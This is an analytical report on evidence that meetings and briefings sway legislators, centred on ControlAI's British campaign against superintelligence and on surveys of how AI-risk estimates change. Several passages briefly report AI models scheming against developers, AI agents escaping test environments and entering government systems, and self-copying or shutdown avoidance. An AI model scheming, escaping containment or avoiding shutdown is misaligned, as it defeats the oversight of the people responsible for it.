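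Legislators in the restaurant group endorsed the policy more often than those in the other two groups, while office meetings did no better than no contact. Reports of the gain differ. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary for Good Authority, gives a difference of more than 25 percentage points, but Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment for a gain of 12 points. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about forty, and the gain was about five to ten people.

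The researchers suggest that people are in a better mood at a restaurant, face fewer interruptions and take the request more seriously because both sides have given up their time. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The restaurant meetings worked least well on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, so the trial does not show that a meal wins over opponents. The request was also small, since a social media post about a budget item commits a legislator to much less than a vote on a contested law.

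Grose and colleagues point out that social lobbying takes place where the public cannot easily observe it, which could look bad for a group that warns about existential risk. Such a group asks politicians to trust its account of a scientific danger, so it has more to lose from a reputation for private dinners than a trade association has. One of the researchers is also a partner in a lobbying firm, which gives her an interest in finding that lobbying works.

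### Researchers who help congressional offices

A team at Pennsylvania State University tried meetings in which the visitors had no policy to promote. In their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, the team first asks congressional staff what they are working on and what they need to know. It then matches each office with researchers in that field, trains the researchers to deal with policymakers, and arranges meetings. The researchers do not lobby, but they may later write fact sheets, testify, or review the wording of a draft bill.

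*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an early pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, suggesting that offices wanted this help. Crowley, Scott and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 2019 with 96 offices and 226 researchers, reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. Offices received either the full programme or publicly available research materials, while researchers received either the programme or a standard course on working with policymakers.

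The team collected every bill that these offices introduced in the following six months and searched those on children and families for language about research evidence. Of these 405 bills, 108 contained it. The number of offices that introduced at least one such bill was 23 percent higher in the programme group than in the comparison group. Popular accounts often report this as a difference in the number of bills instead. In Social Science Space's *Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (2024), for example, the programme's co-developer writes that these legislators introduced 23 percent more bills referring to research.

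The journal article does not make clear whether the 23 percent is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the gap is about six offices for a relative increase and eleven for a percentage-point difference. Either would be a good result for a programme of this kind, but a gap of so few offices is limited evidence for a general rule about Congress.

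The trial measured the use of evidence, not support for a policy. Offices in the programme were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, but they changed how they wrote bills. A bill could count as using evidence simply because it called for a study. In surveys, staff in the programme's offices valued research about 7 percent more highly as a way to understand an issue, but no more highly as a direct basis for policy or as a way to win an argument.

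The developers have argued that such language helps a bill succeed. They report in a 2023 article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, that federal behavioural health bills were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. This is a correlation, and experienced legislators with large staffs probably both cite more research and pass more bills. Adding a citation to a bill with almost no chance of passing is unlikely to save it.

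The programme also affected the researchers. Those who took part kept up their contact with policymakers and learned more about the rules on lobbying, while contact declined over the year in the comparison group. This may be as useful as the effect on bills for a field that has many researchers but few people who know how a legislature works.

### Trust, repetition and useful help

These trials differ in so many ways that no single comparison explains why some meetings worked. The researchers favour trust in the source as the explanation. Camp and colleagues think a nonpartisan staffer has more credibility than an advocate, and an Undark article (2024) about the Research-to-Policy Collaboration similarly describes academics' information as most credible when they have no political agenda. There is a sound reason to expect this, since a legislator learns little from the recommendation of someone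 who would support the bill whatever its merits. A staffer who sometimes reports a flaw, as Zelizer did, gives legislators more reason to believe the favourable briefings.

But an advocate does not have to be neutral to succeed, because the California lobbyist had an obvious interest and still succeeded at the restaurant. Knowing lawmakers personally does not guarantee success, since the veterans' advocate knew the legislature well and did not succeed.

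Legislators may trust other legislators most. In the southern state, many members shared office suites, so Zelizer could study those who had not been briefed on a bill but whose officemate had. Their co-sponsorship rose by 3.5 points, nearly as much as if he had briefed them directly, though in the later interview he put the effect at about 60 percent of that of a briefing. The increase appeared only on bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members ask a colleague when they have to decide. The political scientist Christian Fong told the Niskanen Center that he had found something similar in Congress. When a member joined a committee in the middle of a session, the colleagues who usually co-sponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times a session on the committee's subject.

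Repeated contact has weaker support. Legislators who received Zelizer's briefing and also had a briefed officemate increased their co-sponsorship by 11.8 points, more than the two separate effects combined. However, this group included only 88 combinations of legislator and bill, and its members heard the information from two people rather than twice from the same person. The northern lobbyist sent information about the same programmes to many of the same legislators in consecutive years. Those who received it both times endorsed the programmes once in 85 opportunities, compared with twice in 85 for those who never received it. None of these trials varied the number of meetings, so the common advice to build a long relationship rests on experience and testimony.

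The idea that lawmakers respond to help with work they already want done fits more of the results. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration was designed around this idea. Zelizer's briefings saved legislators from studying bills they would have to take a position on, and helped most with those already sympathetic to the sponsor. The restaurant meetings also worked best on allies. Lawmakers in a legislature with few staff may badly need such help. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interviewee recalled that after budget cuts to the legislature's own research staff, "the people who were subject matter experts were the lobbyists now". Interviewees in the same study also said that political calculation often outweighs research on controversial subjects.

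Zelizer found that the effect of a briefing did not rise steadily with the number of veterans' bills a legislator had co-sponsored in the previous session, so a briefing does not seem to work only by prompting committed supporters to sign. A meeting seems able to move people who lean towards a proposal but do not know enough about it. None of these trials showed how to move people who lean against it.

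### Briefings on existential risk

Veterans' bills are close to ideal for this method. Almost everyone wishes veterans well, few voters follow the details, and in 2015 no registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a senator's mind about a prominent national dispute. If his pooled estimate held for a bill on pandemic preparedness, briefing a hundred legislators would win four or five co-sponsors, with a plausible range from one to eight. A law that restricted AI companies would face paid opponents, so the gain would probably be smaller.

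The content of the meeting would also differ. Zelizer told legislators what a bill would do about a problem that everyone agreed existed. Someone who briefs a lawmaker on engineered pathogens or superintelligence often has to establish first that the danger is real, and these trials did not test whether a briefing can do that.

An organisation that wants a particular law is in the same position as the veterans' advocate, whatever its expertise. It could ask a neutral person, such as a university researcher or a member of the legislature's own staff, to explain the issue instead. Caucuses offer one opportunity, because they usually have no staff of their own and invite outside experts to speak. But using a neutral briefer could lose the organisation support, because the briefer is free to mention a proposal's faults. When Zelizer did so, support for the bill fell.

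A group with several proposals, for example on DNA synthesis, asteroid surveys and the reporting of AI accidents, could also test whether its meetings work. It could draw lots to decide which proposals to raise with each legislator, then record which ones each legislator supports. Every legislator would still get a meeting. The method needs proposals that legislators can support separately, so it would not suit a group with a single demand.

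## The campaign to brief parliamentarians on extinction risk from AI

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its campaign in Britain tries to convince lawmakers that an unfamiliar danger is real, which none of the trials of meetings tested. The organisation began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, which mentions the risk of extinction from AI, and in September a supporter introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The government does not support the bill. The campaign is the best-documented attempt to win over politicians on an existential risk through briefings, but most of the documents come from the campaign itself or from people close to it.

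### Cold contact, a briefing and a request

The campaign has five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and action in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work with British parliamentarians, describes her approach in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to those with no known interest worked better than she had expected. She kept following up with those who did not reply, and she tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

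A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. More than 80 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. She therefore opens by showing them a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and points out the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI scientists, and of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she opened with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, listeners would ask how, and would have little reason to trust a stranger's answer.

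She then explains what worries these people. Developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully explain what it has learned. She cites experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, and compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This answers the charge of hype well by showing that the experts are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

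The meeting ends with a request to sign the statement. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but does not ask for a ban. A signatory need not believe that extinction is likely, since the statement only reports what others have said about that risk, and a Labour member who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its word. Signing still means taking a public position, and García Martínez trusts it more than praise, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time.

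The first signatures were the hardest to get. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support grew steadily from about ten signatories to 40 or 50, at roughly the pace of the briefings. It then grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. The spread between colleagues resembles Zelizer's finding that legislators were influenced by an officemate's briefing. García Martínez also credits factors outside the campaign, including the visible speed of AI development and harms such as sexualised deepfakes.

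### Signatures, meetings and staff time

The most detailed assessment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism.

They count 93 signatories at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff did this work over sixteen months:

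125 ÷ (3 × 16/12) = 125 ÷ 4 ≈ 31 signatories per staff-year.

The number of signatories per staff-year depends on the start date. The evaluators count from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September, and did so systematically from November. Counting from September gives twenty months and 25 signatories per staff-year. Counting only Westminster, over the original sixteen months, gives 23. Any of these rates would be good for a new organisation, although ControlAI had at least six other staff, who presumably helped by producing polls, press coverage and tools for constituents.

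The reported conversion rate does not by itself account for the total number of signatures. The evaluators report more than 160 meetings and say that about 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the cause signed after being briefed. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, but the evaluators write that all 125 signatories "came from" these meetings. They also say that the rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began, which must explain much of the gap of 47. They attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The 160 meetings may include follow-ups and meetings with staff alone. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 14 of them to staff without a parliamentarian present.

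The rate has also risen. In May 2025 she reported that one in three lawmakers signed. If that was true of the first 70, about 60 percent of the next 90 must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5 percent. She may have become more persuasive, or the growing list of names may have reassured people. But supporters also tend to introduce her to people who already agree with them, which would raise the rate even if the briefing had not improved.

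ControlAI's 125 signatories make up closer to 7 percent of all British parliamentarians, though the evaluators put the share at about 8.9 percent. Their figure implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians. The Commons and the devolved legislatures had 929 seats between them, which would leave fewer than 480 members for the House of Lords, when it had more than 700.

The 48.5 percent rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. According to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, the British campaign began with cold outreach to all lawmakers, and about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, had signed by May. The 7 percent figure includes everyone who ignored the invitation, as an intention-to-treat analysis would. But neither figure measures the effect of a briefing, because nobody knows how many of the same people would have signed if ControlAI had emailed them the statement without briefing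 them.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They chose the campaigns for variety, and all eight were fairly successful. Two recruited no parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from 1,152 local councillors, and Greenpeace collected them from voters. The table shows the other six, with rates calculated from the evaluation's totals and its estimates of how many staff worked on Parliament.

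| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Per year | Per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
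| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | about 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak, in 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's briefings compare well with Zero Hour's grassroots campaign, but not as clearly as the evaluators suggest. They consider Zero Hour the closest counterpart to ControlAI and conclude that ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member. They estimate that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. Their conclusion holds if it had two, but if it had only one, Zero Hour won more endorsements per staff member.

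The ranking also changes if one counts only MPs, whose votes decide most legislation. ControlAI signed up about 35 MPs a year, as did Zero Hour, which signed up 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge averaged 87 a year and the Big Ask 118. ControlAI's overall lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of devolved legislatures. Peers never face an election, so they risk less by taking an unusual position.

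The averages also cover different periods: sixteen months, five years and forty years. A campaign usually signs up its most sympathetic targets first, so a sixteen-month average makes a campaign look better than a five-year average would, and much better than a forty-year one. Comparing each campaign's first sixteen months would have been fairer, but the evaluators did not do this.

The campaigns also asked for different levels of commitment. Adding a name to a motion, as the Big Ask requested, commits an MP to very little, and the evaluators are right to treat it as a weaker commitment than signing a statement about extinction. However, they rate ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's request to back a specific bill. Backing a bill seems the stronger commitment, because a bill has clauses that opponents can attack and a minister may resent, while ControlAI's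 statement leaves the content of the regulation open.

The evaluators' strongest argument is that ControlAI had little to start with. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman, won Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and campaigned for a referendum that 61 percent of the public already wanted. ControlAI had no such allies, and the only sitting legislator the evaluators found who had already signed a statement on extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, an American congressman.

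The issue was not entirely new in Westminster when ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and its government set up an institute to study the dangers. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reports that in February 2024, months before ControlAI's first briefing, a Lords committee thought the government was already paying too much attention to threats to human existence. By early 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was publicly calling a loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic". ControlAI was therefore recruiting in a legislature where ministers of both main parties had made the subject respectable.

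lgonza and the co-author concede that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing. They still think it clear that ControlAI was the major contributor, because parliamentarians had spoken out so strongly only in Britain. This is a reasonable argument, but Britain also differed from other countries in having the summit and the institute. The evaluators go on to describe further funding for ControlAI as among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk. Their comparison counts signatures and staff, which is not enough to support a claim about cost-effectiveness in preventing extinction.

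### How large a fair test would need to be

A randomised trial could settle whether the briefings cause people to sign, and it need not be large. A standard approximation gives the number of lawmakers needed in each of two groups:

n per group ≈ 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who would sign without a briefing and p₂ the share who would sign with one. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose 5 percent would sign without a briefing and 48 percent with one. Then

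n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.43² ≈ 13.

Thirteen lawmakers per group would be enough because the supposed effect is so large, but the approximation is rough for groups this small, so twenty would be safer. ControlAI could take forty lawmakers who have agreed to a meeting, brief a randomly chosen half now, and brief the rest in three months. Just before the second set of meetings, it would compare the number of signatures in each group. Everyone would still get a briefing, and ControlAI has already held more than 160 meetings, enough to have run this trial several times.

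The waiting group should receive the statement by email, so that the trial can separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of being asked to support the statement. Supporters would also have to avoid recruiting colleagues in that group, which may be difficult if support now spreads from member to member.

Drawing lots earlier, to decide whom to invite, would require more lawmakers. If a fifth of those invited accepted, and the briefing had the same effect on them, the share of the invited group who signed would rise from 5 percent to only 13.6 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 175 lawmakers per group, which is still feasible in the Commons.

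Smaller effects are another matter. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680.

That is more than the whole House of Commons for each group. The effect of briefings on votes may well be as small as the gain in co-sponsorship from Zelizer's briefings, and his method of spreading briefings over many bills does not suit a campaign with one cause. A trial could therefore show whether briefings win signatures, but probably not whether they change how Parliament votes. The available evidence on votes is a case history.

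### From signatures to a bill

By December 2025 some MPs were calling for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles, according to García Martínez. The following month members of the House of Lords raised the subject in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium, though one speaker on 8 January complained that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" and urged the government not to squander a booming industry (Parallel Parliament, 2026). People close to the campaign describe its role differently. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says it "sparked" both debates, while García Martínez writes only that members raised the threat in them and that ControlAI's staff attended one by invitation.

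The first attempt at legislation was an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment, NC12, would have let ministers acquire "last-resort" powers to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A minister could have acted only if an important network or information system had been compromised, AI had contributed to the compromise, and a catastrophic risk had resulted. Catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

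The amendment would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. The minister would have had to explain any use of the power to Parliament within seven days, and report twice a year on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". The amendment would not have stopped a company from developing superintelligence, but a working shutdown procedure would have been a more concrete gain than signatures.

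NC12 was debated with other proposed clauses on 16 June. The Commons voted on three amendments that day, but not on NC12 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). All three lost. The best supported got 162 votes against 246, so the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May were far too few to carry an amendment against the government on their own.

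On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for new legislation. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate superintelligent systems, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Their letter, which ControlAI published, also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

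A ban is a much stronger demand than the original statement, and more than 70 names is not far below the 93 that ControlAI had at Westminster in May. The overlap between the two lists is uncertain, but the number suggests that support for the statement was more than politeness. The government was not persuaded and said the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but its chances were poor even for a backbench bill because ministers opposed it.

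Of the five stages of outcome, the campaign has achieved a great deal at the public position stage and very little at the decision stage. The evaluators counted 125 signatures and 20 public statements from the briefings by May, and eleven co-sponsors for NC12, but none of this had changed the law.

### The government and Parliament in autumn 2026

Official interest in AI risk grew sharply in the autumn, but most of it has no documented connection to ControlAI. The closest link is Sobel, who also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. On 14 September the committee called for a new AI law and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It based its case on threats to human rights, such as AI-assisted decisions made about people without their knowledge. Sobel is one of many members, and the chair's support for ControlAI does not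 show that the campaign shaped the report.

In October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety, just after questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) cites whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from national and international security officials as the reasons.

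Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It finds that frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks, and identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the government has no legal right to examine models, and companies have no duty to report incidents or to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Five months after NC12 failed to get a vote, the committee also wants the government to have the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and is collecting evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue through the G20.

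Several of these proposals resemble what ControlAI has asked for. In 2025 García Martínez advocated an independent regulator and a licence for training the most powerful models. But the committee's summary attributes the loss of trust in AI to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and entered government systems, and it does not mention the campaign. A written submission from ControlAI would prove little about its influence by itself, since anyone can submit evidence to an inquiry. A recommendation that followed ControlAI's wording, or a committee member who said that a briefing had changed their mind, would be stronger evidence.

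Burnham also changed his emphasis. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Eleven weeks after the September letter, he was pursuing something close to the second of its two requests.

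The letter may have had an effect, but other explanations fit the timing at least as well. AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before Burnham spoke. The government's AI Security Institute had reported "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and the business committee had raised the idea of a G20 convention twelve days earlier. The campaign may have made it easier for Burnham to speak by ensuring that many parliamentarians already knew the argument, as ControlAI intended, but this kind of influence is the hardest to demonstrate. In any case, a principle of human control is much weaker than a ban.

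### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea credits this work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings, at which two ControlAI representatives testified alongside several researchers. More than 30 MPs and senators then backed a call for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Because the Canadian result came from a different legislature and a more demanding request, it suggests that the method does not depend entirely on British conditions or on García Martínez's personal skill.

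In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until new safety rules are in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions endorsements from employees of leading AI companies and calls for regulation from the heads of those companies, but does not indicate that ControlAI's briefings prompted the bill. If the bill came about without the briefings, it weakens the claim that British lawmakers would have stayed silent without ControlAI. The German campaign also has one employee and is at an early stage.

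### Whether to name extinction

Before the campaign, several MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. The advice was sensible, and it matched what officials had told Nathan and Hyams. ControlAI kept the word, and 125 parliamentarians signed. This is a reason for other campaigners to give less weight to the same warning from a few insiders.

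This does not show that the blunt message works better than a milder one. ControlAI never offered a version without the word, so a softer statement might have won more signatures or fewer. It can count the people who signed, but not those who declined a meeting because the subject sounded absurd, or who now take the organisation less seriously. The message is also less blunt than its reputation suggests. The statement attributes the concern to Nobel laureates and company heads, and García Martínez advises against simply announcing that AI poses an extinction risk.

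Supporters of plain speaking make a good case that a lawmaker who signs after hearing only about deepfakes and fraud will probably go on to support laws against those, which would do little to prevent the development of superintelligence. An advocate who hides the main concern also risks losing the lawmaker's trust when it comes out. García Martínez argues that the message has to be the same for every audience because parliamentarians talk to one another.

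The other side can point to what gets people interested. García Martínez herself reports that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate. The 2024 Lords committee wanted the government to concentrate on cyberattacks and child abuse material, and dismissed the larger fears as exaggerated. A reader of her 2025 post complained that critics of AI sound both too technical and too apocalyptic, and so give ordinary people nothing they can use.

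In Britain the language became milder as proposals moved closer to law. The campaign statement mentions extinction. NC12, which ControlAI helped to draft, refers to emergencies, disrupted services and harm to human life, but not to extinction. The business committee's summary discusses trust, incidents and gaps in regulation. Campaigners may be able to name extinction in a briefing to explain why the issue matters and describe nearer dangers in a bill that proposes a specific power, provided that the two do not contradict each other.

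Advocates could test the wording more easily than the effect on votes. They could email each lawmaker one of two statements, identical except that only one mentions extinction, and count the signatures. To distinguish a 5 percent response rate from a 10 percent one, they would need about 430 lawmakers for each version. Most national parliaments are too small for such a test, but it would require only a small fraction of America's state legislators.

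## Whether hearing the case changes people's estimates of the risk

A signature on ControlAI's statement shows that a lawmaker was willing to be listed, but not how likely that lawmaker thinks extinction is or whether the briefing changed the estimate. Researchers who ask people directly for their estimates have studied other groups, including people at a public lecture, skilled forecasters and AI specialists. They find that an hour's talk can raise the estimates of people new to the subject, while months of argument barely change the estimates of people who already know it.

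### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares evaluated their own event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the results for the 89 people who answered both times.

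For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most respondents (54 of 89) chose the same range both times.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
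|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all, and their estimate also rose. The groups began with similar estimates, so the informed people did not move up less simply because they started closer to the top of the scale. But the groups are small. Even if self-described experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten experts did. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior exposure only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little.

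The audience chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its average estimate at the start was 50 percent. AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent in 2023 when they answered a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Sceptical officials might react quite differently.

Drop-out could also have inflated the result. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have dropped out because the talk did not impress them. If none of the forty changed their estimate, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and it would be smaller still if some lowered theirs.

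Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, and there was no comparison group to show how large it was. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the observed split between upward and downward moves than if both were equally common. That makes luck a poor explanation for the change, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. They did not survey the audience again, so the change may have faded within days.

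### Months of argument between informed people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. About half were specialists in the risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and revised them. Next, the organisers merged teams of specialists with teams of superforecasters, who debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

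In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about AI. Participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a question will not resolve for decades and they face no embarrassment for being wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. Advocates who make the same mistake will expect too much agreement from their listeners.

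The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Eleven "concerned" specialists and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments.

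Each group changed its estimate by about a fifth, but the concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived.

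Participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them.

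This was a much harder test than a first briefing, because the institute chose people for their disagreement. The concerned participants came through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Experts in other fields are often this stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and most of the others called it complicated.

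### How the forecasts have fared

The superforecasters' doubts about AI now look less justified in one respect, because they underestimated how fast it would progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, against 24.6 percent from the specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This has continued, according to Todd (2026), whose *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored forecasts against the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most.

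An advocate can fairly use this record to argue that AI is advancing faster than most people expected, but it does not show who is right about extinction. Across all 38 resolved questions, which covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate participants were about as worried about existential risk as the least accurate.

The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap between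 them. Individually, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer. The question concerns AI's importance, which could be good or bad. Still, nine months of AI progress seem to have brought these two groups closer together than the tournament's debates did, as the sceptics of 2023 might have predicted.

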